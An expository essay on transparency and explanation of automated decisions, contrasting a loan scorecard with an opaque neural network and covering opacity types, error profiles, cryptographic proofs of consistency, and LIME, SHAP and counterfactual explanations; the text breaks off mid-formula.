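# Transparency and explanation in automated decisions that humans cannot follow

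## Automated decisions and three sources of opacity

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes or largely determines. For example, a bank's software rejects a credit card application, a welfare agency's program stops a claimant's benefits, or an employer's screening tool discards a résumé before a recruiter opens it. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, adds the refusal of bail and the allocation of donor organs. In Wisconsin, a judge sentenced a man after reading a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from one to ten.

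The definition includes decisions that a human signs. Ireland's Data Protection Commission uses a narrower one. Its *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* counts processing as automated only if it runs without human intervention and has legal or other significant effects on someone. That excludes decisions by the judge in Wisconsin and by the loan officer who reads a score and types "declined". In *Through A Glass, Darkly*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2020) gives a reason to include such decisions: most people trust an automated system's analysis more than their own, and the more mechanical their role becomes, the more readily they accept the system's suggestions.

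Such systems are common, at least in finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 75% of firms used AI and that 55% of the uses involved some automated decision-making. Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026) reports that adoption had reached 86% by the October 2026 edition of the survey. These figures are only a rough guide to how many people receive automated decisions, because they count firms and uses, and many of the uses don't involve judging a customer.

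When an automated decision goes against someone, the usual proposal is transparency, which means disclosing that the system exists, what it is for, what data and code it runs on, and how often it errs. An explanation is an account that lets a given person understand why a particular decision came out as it did. Disclosure provides an explanation with little extra work for some systems, but may not provide one at all for others. Two ways of deciding on the same loan show the difference most clearly.

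### A scorecard and a network

Suppose a lender uses a points scorecard with a pass mark of 25. One applicant's card looks like this:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Income | +30 |
| Two missed payments, at −10 each | −20 |
| Years at one address | +8 |
| Total | 18 |

The lender refuses the loan. Anyone who can add can see why, and that with one fewer missed payment the total would have been 28 and the lender would have approved the loan. The applicant can check whether both missed payments happened, or argue that the card should not reward years at one address. Publishing the card is enough to make all this possible.

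Real scorecards are longer but work in the same way. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey of the field, describes them as linear models that assign positive or negative points to each feature, and finds them suited mostly to tasks where every predictor has a clear influence. Poretschkin and Naeven (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, built two from a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. In the extract they print, a person with no payments 30 to 59 days late gets 8 points, a person with one gets −13, and a person with two or more gets −29. They report that scorecards remain widespread in consumer lending, and that developers keep them legible by following the convention that each feature should push the score in only one direction, so that a worse payment record never raises the score.

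The pass mark, unlike the points, reflects how much risk the lender will accept. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) gives the example of a lender who accepts borrowers with up to a 10% chance of serious delinquency. On that paper's five-item card, where points count against the borrower, the 10% limit corresponds to a total of 10. A stricter lender could use the same card with a lower pass mark.

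Now suppose the lender replaces the card with a neural network. The network takes 50 inputs, among them income, missed payments and years at the current address, each written as a number. The inputs feed a first hidden layer of 200 units, which feeds a second hidden layer of 200 units, which feeds a single output. ("Hidden" means only that the layer lies between input and output.) Each unit does a small sum. It multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the products together, adds one further number, its bias, and passes on the result if it is positive and zero if it is not. For a unit in the first layer:

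unit output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₀x₅₀ + b)

The output unit computes one more weighted sum, z, and converts it to a probability of default with the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The lender refuses the loan if p is above its limit.

The network has 50 × 200 = 10,000 weights into the first hidden layer, 200 × 200 = 40,000 between the hidden layers and 200 into the output, for a total of 50,200. It also has 401 biases, one for each hidden unit and one for the output.

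Nobody chooses these 50,601 numbers. Training sets them. The lender's engineers assemble the files of past borrowers whose loans have run their course, so that each file carries a known outcome, y, equal to 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. They start the network with small random weights, run a file through it and measure the error with a loss function, commonly

L = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

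If a borrower defaulted and the network had put the chance of default at 0.2, the loss is 1.61. Had it put the chance at 0.8, the loss would be 0.22. The chain rule of calculus then gives, for every weight and bias, how fast the loss would change if that one number moved slightly, and the training program moves each number a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − η × (∂L/∂w)

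where η is a small step size. The program repeats this over batches of files, many thousands of times, and usually stops when the loss on a set of borrowers held back from training no longer falls. The engineers choose the inputs, the layout, the loss function and the past borrowers. They never write down what a missed payment should cost.

They cannot read it off afterwards either. The missed-payments input enters the first layer through 200 separate weights, and each unit there mixes it with the other 49 inputs. From the first layer it can reach the output by 200 × 200 = 40,000 routes. A unit whose sum falls below zero sends nothing forward, so which routes are open depends on the rest of the file. A missed payment therefore has no fixed effect on the result. It may count heavily against one applicant and hardly at all against another, and for some unusual combination of inputs it could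 even improve the result, which the scorecard convention rules out.

A single weight has no fixed meaning either. If an engineer swaps two units in a hidden layer, along with all their weights, the table of numbers changes but every decision stays the same. Retraining from a different random start usually produces a completely different table with about the same accuracy.

None of this is secret in the ordinary sense. A clerk with a printout of the weights could work through the applicant's file by hand in about fourteen hours, at one multiplication a second. The clerk would get the correct probability but have no reason to give the applicant. The clerk could also run the file again with one missed payment instead of two and see whether the refusal became an approval. Chesterman counts such experiments among the advantages that algorithms have over human decision-makers, and the result would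 be useful to the applicant. But it would be a finding about one file, whereas the scorecard's minus 10 applies to every applicant.

Learning from data does not by itself make a system opaque. Developers also fit the points on modern scorecards to past loans, generally by logistic regression, a standard statistical method. Poretschkin and Naeven set out a useful scale. In plain logistic regression, people fix the form of the formula in advance and the data determine the numbers. In a decision tree learned from data, the data also determine where the branches fall, though a person can still write out the finished tree as rules. Deep networks are at the far end of the scale, because training also shapes the features on which the decision depends. The 200 quantities in the example's second hidden layer are such features. They have no names, and there is no reason to expect that each matches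 anything a loan officer would recognise, such as thrift or bad luck.

A model's size also matters. *Automating Credit Card Limit Adjustments Using Machine Learning* (2025) describes a network far smaller than the one in the loan example, with four hidden layers of 4, 4, 6 and 8 units. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) puts leading language models at hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters (weights and biases together). One trillion is about twenty million times the number in the loan example.

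### Proprietary, complex and natural opacity

Chesterman defines opacity as the quality of being difficult to understand or explain. Opacity is always relative to a person. Müller observes that the person affected by a system's output often cannot know how the system reached it. He adds that if the system uses machine learning, an expert typically cannot know either, and may not even know what pattern the system detected. Chesterman divides the causes of opacity into three types, according to what a court or a government could do about each.

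Proprietary opacity arises when a company that has invested in a system keeps the details secret to protect them from competitors. COMPAS is the standard case. Its developer, Equivant, treats the algorithm as a trade secret, and Eric Loomis, the man sentenced in Wisconsin, could not see how it had produced his score. Yet the method seems fairly ordinary. Chesterman reports that the score for violent reoffending comes from an equation that uses the defendant's schooling, present age, age at first arrest, and any record of violence or of failing to comply. In its manual, the company compares the method to a car insurer's estimate of the risk of an accident. Such an equation is closer to the scorecard than to the network. A court order to disclose it would remove most of the opacity, although the Wisconsin courts upheld the sentence with the formula still secret. Courts can also refuse to hear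 evidence from a closed system. In *People v Fortin* (2017), a California case that Chesterman cites, the court excluded a piece of software partly because its developer would not share the formula with other scientists.

Complex opacity arises when understanding a system takes specialist skill. Chesterman is describing systems that grow over the years as different people add to them, but that someone could still explain in principle. After fifteen years of patches, for example, the lender's scorecard might have separate tables for each region and exceptions that a departed manager asked for. The applicant would not understand the code, but a competent programmer with time and access could trace the 18 points to their source and tell the applicant or a judge what happened. Governments and courts have long called on experts for such explanations, so Chesterman thinks complex opacity raises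 no especially new problem for the law, and takes the same view of trade secrets.

Natural opacity is Chesterman's term for opacity that comes from how a system learned, and that neither a court order nor an expert can remove. The paper's example is AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, which beat the grandmaster Lee Sedol in 2016. Its programmers could not explain how it had arrived at its strategies. Lee later said that no human would have played one of its moves in the first game, and it became clear only afterwards that the move had prepared the win. The loan network is also naturally opaque. A judge could order the lender to hand over all 50,601 numbers, and an expert could confirm that they produce the refusal and measure how often the network errs on other borrowers, but the applicant would still not know why the loan was refused.

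One system can be opaque in more than one of these ways. For example, a lender may well keep its neural network secret. A court order to disclose the network helps somewhat, because outsiders can then test it. But they will also find a difficulty that the secrecy had hidden, which is that people cannot follow how the network reaches its decisions.

Jenna Burrell had already proposed a similar classification in 2016, in an article that Chesterman cites. As *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) summarises it, Burrell distinguished intentional secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy (the gap between people who write code and people who do not) and the opacity that machine learning produces at scale. Burrell's purpose was also practical, namely to match each form of opacity to the technical or non-technical measures that might prevent harm. The two lists are nearly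 the same but differ somewhat in the middle category, which Burrell attributes to what the reader has not learned and Chesterman to how much the system demands of the reader.

Neither list draws a sharp line between a very complex system and a naturally opaque one. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), which adopts Chesterman's three categories, treats natural opacity as inherent in the technology. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) treats it more as a matter of degree, at least in part. Some people are competent to understand a model in principle but cannot do so in practice, because it has too many weights and connections for anyone to work through. On that view, a network with four or five units might only be complex, while the 50,200 weights in the loan example would be too many for an expert to work through. But the same work holds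 that machine learning is often opaque in principle as well, because the system forms its own model of the patterns in the data. Chesterman's category requires only the weaker claim that experts cannot now turn such a network into reasons a person can follow, not that they never will.

### When the system supplies reasons

Chesterman's *AI's "Black Box" Problem*, a short version of his argument, opens with a sentencing program that produces a high risk score and no reason for it. A missing answer is no longer the typical problem, because a lender can now give the applicant's file to a language model, a very large network trained on text, and get a paragraph of fluent reasons in seconds. The paragraph might mention the two missed payments and the modest income, and it might be right. Foundation models, the broad class that includes language models, already made up 17% of AI uses in the Bank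 of England's 2024 survey.

An explanation can be fluent even if the factors it cites did not affect the decision. The model generates its explanation the same way it generates any other text, by calculation over its weights, and *Brokerage in the Black Box* argues that even full access to the weights may not reveal what caused a particular output. The applicant therefore still needs a way to check whether the explanation is true.

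### Three responses to natural opacity

If neither a court order nor an expert is enough to make a decision understandable, Chesterman leaves three responses open: develop new forms of explanation, accept that some machine-made decisions cannot be explained, or conclude that machines should not make some decisions.

These would mean different things for the refused applicant. Under a new form of explanation, the lender might use a separate method to produce a simplified account of the refusal, and the applicant would have to ask how faithful it was. If society accepts unexplained decisions, the lender must provide evidence that the network predicts defaults well across thousands of borrowers, but the applicant gets no reasons for their own refusal. If the law reserves the decision for a human, a loan officer must weigh the file and answer for the result, which would certainly be slower and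 perhaps less accurate.

For Chesterman, the right response to an opaque decision depends on what is wrong with it. If it is a bad decision that nobody was in a position to catch, more rigorous testing could be enough. If it conceals discrimination, auditors need to examine how the system treats different groups. Good results can be enough in medicine, where regulators approve drugs on the strength of clinical trials even when it is unclear how the drugs work. Chesterman finds courts harder, because public reasoning is part of what gives a judgment its authority. A criminal sentence given without reasons would lack that authority even if the system that produced it had an excellent statistical record.

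## What disclosing a system shows and what it leaves unexplained

Suppose the lender posts all 50,601 numbers of its network online, along with the training program, the list of 50 inputs, the risk limit above which it refuses a loan, and the network's error rates. This lender is about as transparent as a lender can be, but a refused applicant who downloads the file will find a long column of decimals and won't be able to tell from it why the loan was refused.

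The applicant still has neither an explanation of the refusal nor a justification for it. A justification gives reasons why a decision was right or permitted, rather than what caused it. A list of weights cannot show that the lender's limit is sensible, or that the law allows the lender to consider how long an applicant has lived at one address.

Transparency, explanation and justification can each exist without the others. A loan officer who admits to refusing everyone from a certain street has fully explained the refusal but not justified it. A lender that keeps its scorecard secret can still explain a refusal by telling the applicant that two missed payments took 20 points off their score and that they would have been approved with only one. A lender might also justify using its network by showing that it makes fewer mistakes than the old scorecard and breaks no law, yet be unable to explain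 any individual refusal. But transparency does support the other two. The applicant who is told about the 20 points has to take the lender's word for it unless somebody can check the scorecard.

Writers disagree about how much "transparency" should cover. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) takes up David Heald's distinction between nominal transparency, where an organisation only provides information, and effective transparency, where the people concerned can also understand and use it. *Black box medicine and transparency* (Ordish, Brigden and Hall, 2020) follows the philosopher Onora O'Neill, for whom transparency requires only that someone disclose a certain kind of content, whether or not anyone receives or understands it. The narrower definition is more convenient here because it counts the lender's upload as transparency and lets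 us ask whether such uploads help, whereas a definition that required comprehension would exclude the upload from the start.

### The argument that disclosure is not explanation

The argument has three premises:

- An explanation must let its recipient grasp what led to the decision.
- Disclosure hands over documents, code or numbers.
- When a system is naturally opaque, no available recipient can get from the documents, code or numbers to a grasp of what led to the decision.

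It follows that disclosing a naturally opaque system does not, by itself, explain its decisions.

A person can grasp what led to something without following every step. Ordish and colleagues give the example of snow that melts because warmer weather has arrived, which is a good explanation even though it cites no law of physics. The failure of the O-ring seals explains the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and most of the other facts about that flight can be left out. What to leave out depends on the question. The refused applicant may want to know why a neighbour with the same income got a loan, while an auditor may want to know why the network refuses so many people under 25, and an answer to one would be useless to the other. So the requirement is fairly modest. The recipient must grasp something true that made a difference to the outcome and bears on what they asked.

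*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that when someone exercises power over others, the audience must understand the reason for a decision well enough to judge whether that use of power is justified. It is not enough for the reason to exist somewhere inside the process. This requirement concerns legitimacy, and the argument about explanation does not depend on it.

Most disclosure means handing over documents, code or numbers, and a disclosed document may contain an explanation. Publishing the three-line scorecard both discloses the system and explains the refusal. The lender's files contain no such document for the network. Somebody would have to write one, and Chesterman thinks it exceedingly difficult to write an account that is complete, that an ordinary person can follow, and that neither reveals trade secrets nor helps people game the system.

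The argument therefore depends mostly on the well-supported claim that no available recipient can understand the decision from the files. According to *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022), even a system's creators, with the source code, architecture, trained parameters and all the datasets, find it difficult or impossible to see how these combine to form a decision. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) write in *Accountable Algorithms* that a reviewer learns very little from the source code of a machine learning system, because it contains the learning method and not the rule the system learned.

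Even without reading the weights, the applicant, or a friend who can program, could load them onto a laptop and repeat the clerk's experiment of running the applicant's file with one missed payment instead of two. Whether the result counts as an explanation, and how far to trust it, depends on the separate methods that produce post-hoc explanations. Publishing the network does not explain the refusal, but it may give somebody the means to construct an explanation, which a printed policy statement would not. The form of the disclosure also matters, because the same 50,601 numbers are far more useful in a file that runs than in a scanned printout.

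### Who examines what the lender publishes

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford's *Seeing without knowing* (2018) lists ten limits of transparency as an ideal. The one closest to the argument above is that seeing inside a system is different from understanding how it behaves. People come to understand complex systems largely by interacting with them, as children do with construction kits and as the applicant does by experimenting with the running network. The paper also describes a technical limit. When several image-recognition products failed on people with dark skin, the engineers could not say precisely where the fault lay, although they had complete access to the design. Those failures were discovered because the outputs were visibly wrong, and access to the weights was needed only to work out the cause.

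An organisation can, by accident or on purpose, disclose so much material that nobody finds the important item. A disclosure also describes a system only at one point in time. If the lender retrains its network every month, the weights it publishes in June won't include those used to refuse the applicant in April, unless it keeps and publishes every version.

Some of the other limits on the list have little to do with opacity. Transparency leaves individuals to find and interpret information, and it achieves little against organisations that are not embarrassed by exposure, such as the data brokers Ananny and Crawford give as an example. Both limits would apply equally to the three-line scorecard. Ananny and Crawford recommend examining the people, institutions and data around the code as well as the code itself. That is sensible advice for a regulator, but an applicant who learns who bought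 the network, and from whom, still does not know why they were refused.

*Transparent to whom?* (Kemper and Kolkman, 2019) argues that people can be held to account through disclosure only if a critical and informed audience engages with what is disclosed. The paper draws on two and a half years of fieldwork covering eight cases of model use in government and industry. One example is the 2050 Calculator, a UK government model of energy use and emissions, which its developers opened so that anyone could explore the details. The developers noticed that very few people looked at the documentation. They also felt that people had become less inclined to contest the results, apparently because an open model seemed trustworthy.

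The US Congressional Budget Office reviewed Pensim2, a pensions simulation. The office was well placed to do so because it used the same type of model, but for that reason it was unlikely to question that type of model. Even one of Pensim2's developers, who knew how the spreadsheets applied each parameter, had no idea how anyone had arrived at the parameters.

This evidence is fairly thin. The claim about the 2050 Calculator rests on its developers' impressions, and both models inform policy for a whole country, so no particular person had a grievance to pursue. A refused borrower does have one, and a consumer organisation or a newspaper with a data team could pursue it on behalf of thousands. But Kemper and Kolkman are right that nobody should assume a system is being checked just because someone could check it. Likewise, the applicant in the laptop experiment can benefit from a published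 network only if someone has the skill, the time and a reason to test it.

### Proving that everyone faced the same rule

Publishing the full network does not show that the lender used it. Kroll and colleagues observe that a person can know a rule completely and still wonder whether an official applied it to them or singled them out on a whim. They want to guarantee procedural regularity, meaning that the decision-maker applies one announced set of rules consistently in every case. They propose a cryptographic proof of this that works even if the rules stay secret.

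One of their tools is the cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope on a public table. The lender cannot change what is inside, and nobody else can read it. The scorecard makes a better illustration than the network, because its arithmetic is short. In a standard scheme, the steps are these:

1. Everyone agrees on two public numbers, g and h, chosen so that nobody knows how to write one as a power of the other. All arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime.
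2. For each line of the card, the lender picks a secret random number r and computes C = g^m × h^r, where m is the number of points. It publishes the three values of C before any applications arrive.
3. The random r hides m, because every possible m has some r that would give the same C. The lender cannot later claim a different m, because finding a second pair that fits would require solving a problem that the scheme assumes to be infeasible.
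4. Multiplying commitments adds the numbers inside them. The applicant, who has two missed payments, computes C₁ × C₂² × C₃ = g^(30 − 20 + 8) × h^(r₁ + 2r₂ + r₃). This is a commitment to 18, and the applicant has produced it without seeing any of the points.

The applicant now holds a sealed envelope containing their own total. The lender could open it and show the 18, but applicants with different files could then compare totals and solve for the points on the card. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this. It convinces the applicant that a statement is true (here, that the total in the envelope is below the pass mark of 25) and reveals nothing else. A simple version goes like this:

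1. The lender makes a fresh commitment to every failing total that the card allows (24, 23, 22 and so on), shuffles them and hands over the list.
2. The applicant flips a coin.
3. If it lands heads, the lender opens every envelope on the list, and the applicant checks that they hold only failing totals.
4. If it lands tails, the lender picks out one envelope and shows that it holds the same number as the applicant's, without opening either. It does so by revealing the difference between the two random numbers. If the totals match, dividing one commitment by the other leaves only a power of h, which the applicant can check.
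5. They repeat the exercise with a new list.

If the applicant's total were really 30, the lender could prepare a list that would pass on heads or on tails, but not on both. The lender would have an even chance of being caught in each round, and its chance of going uncaught through 40 rounds would be about one in a trillion. The applicant never learns which failing total they had, because a position in a shuffled list doesn't reveal the total.

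More general proof systems can do this for any calculation, including a neural network's, but they need much more computing. The lender would commit once to all 50,601 numbers. Each refused applicant would then get a proof that the committed network, run on their file, gives a risk above the limit. Since applicants supply their own facts, the proof would fail if the lender had refused the loan because it wrongly recorded a third missed payment. Kroll and colleagues apply their approach to the US State Department's diversity visa lottery, where the random draw makes suspicion worse because someone who loses cannot tell from the rules whether the result was rigged.

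With this proof, the applicant can be practically certain that the lender treated them like everyone else, but they know no more than before about why it refused them. The proof supplies part of a justification, but no explanation and hardly any transparency. Even as a justification it is limited, because a lender would pass if it consistently applied a fixed rule of refusing everyone born in March. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that procedural regularity does not show a rule to be good policy. They suggest extending the proofs to some matters of substance, for example that a credit rule takes no account of race, and they stress that designers must build such tools in from the start.

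The Knight Institute's *Transparency’s AI Problem* objects that this kind of accountability lets developers keep their discretion and their secrets as long as they can reassure people that they followed the rules, while giving citizens no say in what the rules should be. The objection is fair, at least when a government is making the decisions. A proof of consistency is valuable once someone with the authority to do so has examined the rule and accepted it, but it cannot replace that examination.

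### Useful disclosures about a system nobody can read

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that people exaggerate how far technical inscrutability prevents useful disclosure. They treat lenders, employers and agencies as agents of the public who may have interests of their own. A lender may skimp on the quality of its system and then resist questions by citing trade secrets or the danger that applicants will game it. Outsiders can't easily tell whether these objections are honest. Cofone and Strandburg therefore look for information that would expose a badly designed system and that no decision-maker has a good reason to withhold, and their main candidate is the error profile.

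An error profile counts a system's mistakes by type and by social group. Cofone and Strandburg call a decision positive if it benefits the person and false if it is mistaken from society's point of view. Under their definition, a lender's refusal of a creditworthy applicant is a false negative. Other writers often use "positive" the opposite way, for a finding of high risk. The terms "wrongful refusal" and "wrongful approval" avoid this confusion.

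A single accuracy figure can conceal a great deal. In one of their examples, a system errs in 10% of cases overall but is 97% accurate for one group and 65% accurate for another. Those numbers fit together if the second group makes up about 22% of applicants, in which case it receives about 77% of the mistakes. Even equal accuracy can hide a difference in who suffers from the errors. Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 applicants, 800 would repay and 200 would default, and that the lender's network produces these results:

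| Per 1,000 applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 30 | 80 |
| Wrongful approvals | 70 | 20 |
| All errors | 100 | 100 |

The network is 90% accurate for both groups, but its errors mostly favour group A and harm group B. Cofone and Strandburg describe the same pattern in COMPAS, the program behind the Wisconsin risk score. Its overall error rates were similar for black and white defendants, but black defendants were more likely to be wrongly predicted to reoffend, and white defendants were more likely to be wrongly predicted not to.

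One proposal would require anyone who uses an automated system for socially important decisions to publish its error profile and the distribution of its outcomes across groups. A strong disparity between groups, or a strong imbalance between types of error, would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the operator could rebut by justifying the pattern. An imbalance can be justified when one type of error is worse than the other. Criminal law deliberately lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent, and wrongly denying food stamps to a hungry family is almost certainly worse than wrongly granting them. If the operator cannot justify the pattern, the regulator could order more disclosure in stages. The risk of people gaming the system matters less at that point, because a system with unjustifiable errors will have to change anyway.

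A lender cannot simply count its wrongful refusals, because people who were refused a loan never had the chance to repay it. Cofone and Strandburg suggest estimating the figure, for example from test data or by reviewing a sample of cases more intensively, and they argue that a decision-maker who cannot produce any error profile has failed a minimum standard. It seems right to put that burden on the decision-maker, but the published profile will often be an estimate that the lender made from its own records.

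A system may also be built to pass inspection. Chesterman notes that Volkswagen wrote code to cheat regulators' emissions tests, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* warns that disclosure stops working as a remedy once a system responds strategically to it.

How much to disclose also depends on who receives it. The public can be given the system's error profile, its objective and the sources of its training data. Applicants need information they can use to correct mistakes or improve their position. The code and the model might go only to independent auditors, an expert agency or a court under a protective order. The EU's Court of Justice also favoured this kind of restricted disclosure in its 2025 Dun & Bradstreet ruling. Cofone and Strandburg admit that any intermediary can have its own interests, and an auditor paid by the lender is the obvious example. Reviewing these systems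 also requires people who understand both lending and data science.

This is consistent with the argument that disclosure is not explanation, because Cofone and Strandburg address whether disclosure is useful. A regulator could learn from the table that the network treats group B badly. A rejected applicant in group B could work out that the lender refused 260 group B applicants per thousand and was wrong about 80 of them, or roughly 31%, but could not tell whether they were among the 80.

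### Five purposes of disclosure

People want disclosure for at least five purposes: to find errors, to detect forbidden grounds, to contest a decision, to learn what to change, and to hold someone accountable. Chesterman names three faults in opaque decisions that help to sort these purposes. Inferior decisions are bad ones that nobody was able to catch. Impermissible decisions rest on a forbidden ground such as race, even if using it improves the predictions. Illegitimate decisions lack the public reasoning on which their authority depends.

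Disclosure works best for finding errors, so it is most useful against inferior decisions. The applicant can check the 50 inputs in their own file without understanding the network, and may discover that one of the missed payments belongs to somebody else. Auditors can look for errors in the system as a whole, and can recognize an absurd pattern without tracing the system's full reasoning. In one audit that Chesterman mentions, a résumé-screening program's two strongest predictors of good job performance were the name Jared and having played lacrosse at high school.

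Detecting whether a decision rested on forbidden grounds is harder, though disclosure may be enough when the system is an ordinary equation. Eric Loomis, the defendant in the Wisconsin case, complained that COMPAS took gender into account. The court replied that he had not shown that gender was a factor in his sentence. Because the formula was secret, it was unclear how COMPAS had used gender. An order to disclose the formula would have answered that question.

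A list of a neural network's inputs that omits sex is little proof that the network ignores sex, because other inputs in combination may stand in for it. Amazon abandoned a résumé-screening program, trained on ten years of data, after its programmers found that it had learned to mark women down. Testers can compare results across groups, or change one detail in a file and run it again. Both methods require access to the system or its outputs, but not an understanding of the weights. A difference between groups is a reason to investigate, but it does not establish that a particular woman lost an interview because of her sex.

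An applicant who wants to contest a refusal can dispute the facts in the file, or object that the lender should not consider years at one address at all. But they cannot argue that the network gave their missed payments too much weight, since nobody can tell them how much weight it gave. Chesterman adds that people who do not know how a decision was made often don't know they have grounds to challenge it. Disclosure on request therefore mainly serves the most motivated people.

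None of Chesterman's three faults covers an applicant's need to learn what to change. A refusal can be accurate, lawful and legitimate, and the applicant will still want to know how to get a loan next year. The error profile doesn't help with this, and the weights help only someone who runs experiments on them. Lenders may object that applicants would use this knowledge to game the system. Cofone and Strandburg reply that gaming is a serious risk only when four conditions hold: the system relies on loose stand-ins for what the lender wants to know, applicants can alter those stand-ins, they can do so with little effort or expense, and doing so improves their score without making them better borrowers. An applicant who responds to a refusal by paying their bills on time is not gaming the system, because doing so makes them a better borrower.

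Disclosing a system can help hold people accountable even when it doesn't explain individual decisions. Although no one chose the network's weights, people chose to buy the network, selected its inputs, set the risk limit and decided how many wrongful refusals to tolerate. They presumably had reasons, and a regulator can demand to hear them. Kroll and colleagues similarly argue that using a system nobody can interpret when an interpretable one is available is itself a design decision.

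Such choices are political when a government makes them, because they determine who bears the risk of error. Chesterman cites cases in welfare, probation and foster care in which governments in effect moved that risk onto their most vulnerable citizens. Voters can debate these choices only if they know about them, and in the United States they often cannot find out. The Knight Institute essay cites a study in which nearly half of 157 uses of AI by federal agencies came from commercial vendors or partnerships with private companies. Freedom of information law covers only records that an agency controls, which often excludes a vendor's code.

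It may be enough for a bank to answer for its choice of system, but in Chesterman's view a court must also give public reasons for the judgment itself. Suppose the judge who sentenced Loomis to six years in prison had published the program's formula and error profile and proved that every defendant faced the same calculation. Loomis would still have been entitled to hear why six years was the right sentence for him, which no disclosure about the program could have explained.

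## Simplified explanations and models built to be readable

When nobody can read an explanation directly from a network, a separate method can produce a simplified account of its decision afterwards, called a post-hoc explanation. This is the first of Chesterman's three responses to natural opacity, and the best-known methods are LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations. All three methods run altered files through the network and summarise the results, much as the applicant did with a laptop, but more systematically.

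### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. The idea is that a function too complicated to describe as a whole may be nearly a straight line close to one point. For the refused applicant, the method works like this:

1. The program makes several thousand copies of the applicant's file and changes some inputs in each copy at random.
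2. It runs every copy through the network and records the probability of default.
3. It gives each copy a weight, π = e^(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the real file and σ sets how far the neighbourhood extends. If σ is 1, a copy at distance 0.5 gets a weight of 0.78 and a copy at distance 2 gets 0.02.
4. It picks a few inputs, say five, and fits a linear formula g to the copies by minimising the sum of π × (network's output − g's output)².

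The coefficients of g are the explanation. They serve as a small scorecard for the applicant, valid only for files like their own. It might show that each missed payment adds nine percentage points to the estimated risk.

Whoever runs LIME has to choose σ and the number of inputs. If the network's output bends sharply even close to the applicant's file, no linear formula will fit it, though Ribeiro and colleagues note that the program can measure and report the fit. They also describe the method as fairly robust to the randomness of the copies, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that the random sampling makes the explanation itself uncertain.

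### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took a formula from game theory that divides a team's winnings among its members. Their method, SHAP, starts from the model's average output over some baseline, such as a sample of past applicants. It then divides the gap between that average and this applicant's output among the inputs. The score for input i is

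φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is any set of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the inputs in S are known. The formula amounts to revealing the applicant's inputs one at a time, measuring how much the expected output changes when input i is revealed, and averaging that change over every possible order.

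This is simple to calculate for the scorecard. If the average applicant has 0.5 missed payments, an applicant with two gets a score of −10 × (2 − 0.5) = −15 for that line. A network with 50 inputs has about a million billion sets S, so the software estimates the scores from a sample of them. It also has to fill in the inputs it treats as unknown, usually as if the inputs were independent. This can produce combinations no real applicant could have, such as being 19 years old with 15 years at one employer.

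Lundberg and Lee prove that only these scores satisfy three conditions. The scores must add up to the gap they divide. An absent input must score zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its score must not fall. These are reasonable rules for dividing up a total, but none concerns what the applicant could do to change the decision.

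### Two lenders with identical scores

Suppose a lenient lender refuses only applicants who have both missed payments and high debt, while a strict lender refuses anyone who has either. Write 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval:

| Applicant has | Lenient lender | Strict lender |
|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 0 | 0 |
| Missed payments only | 0 | 1 |
| High debt only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

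An applicant with both problems asks each lender for Shapley scores, measured against a baseline applicant with a clean record. There are only two orders in which to reveal the inputs, so each gets a weight of one half. If missed payments come first, their contribution is the change from the first row of the table to the second. If they come after high debt, it is the change from the third row to the fourth:

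- Lenient lender: ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = ½
- Strict lender: ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½

The arithmetic for high debt is the same, so both lenders report that missed payments and high debt each accounted for half of the refusal.

Now suppose the missed payments belong to somebody else. If the applicant gets the record corrected, the lenient lender must approve the loan. The strict lender will still refuse it, because high debt is enough on its own. The applicant cannot tell from the scores which situation they are in, so they cannot know whether disputing the entry is worth the trouble. To contest a decision, a person needs to know which facts it depended on and whether the remaining facts would have been enough for the same decision.

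A more realistic baseline doesn't necessarily help. Suppose each lender refuses 4% of its applicants, and the two problems are equally common and unrelated among applicants. The scores then add up to 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, and each problem gets 0.48 under both rules.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who earned £30,000 and would have got the loan on £45,000. To find such statements, they search for an altered file x′ that is as close as possible to the real file x but produces the desired output y′:

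min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term penalizes missing the desired output, y′, and d is the distance between the two files. The program finds the best x′ for some value of λ, then raises λ and searches again until the output is close enough to y′. The search resembles training in reverse, because it adjusts the file while keeping the weights fixed.

The result depends heavily on how d measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest

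d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

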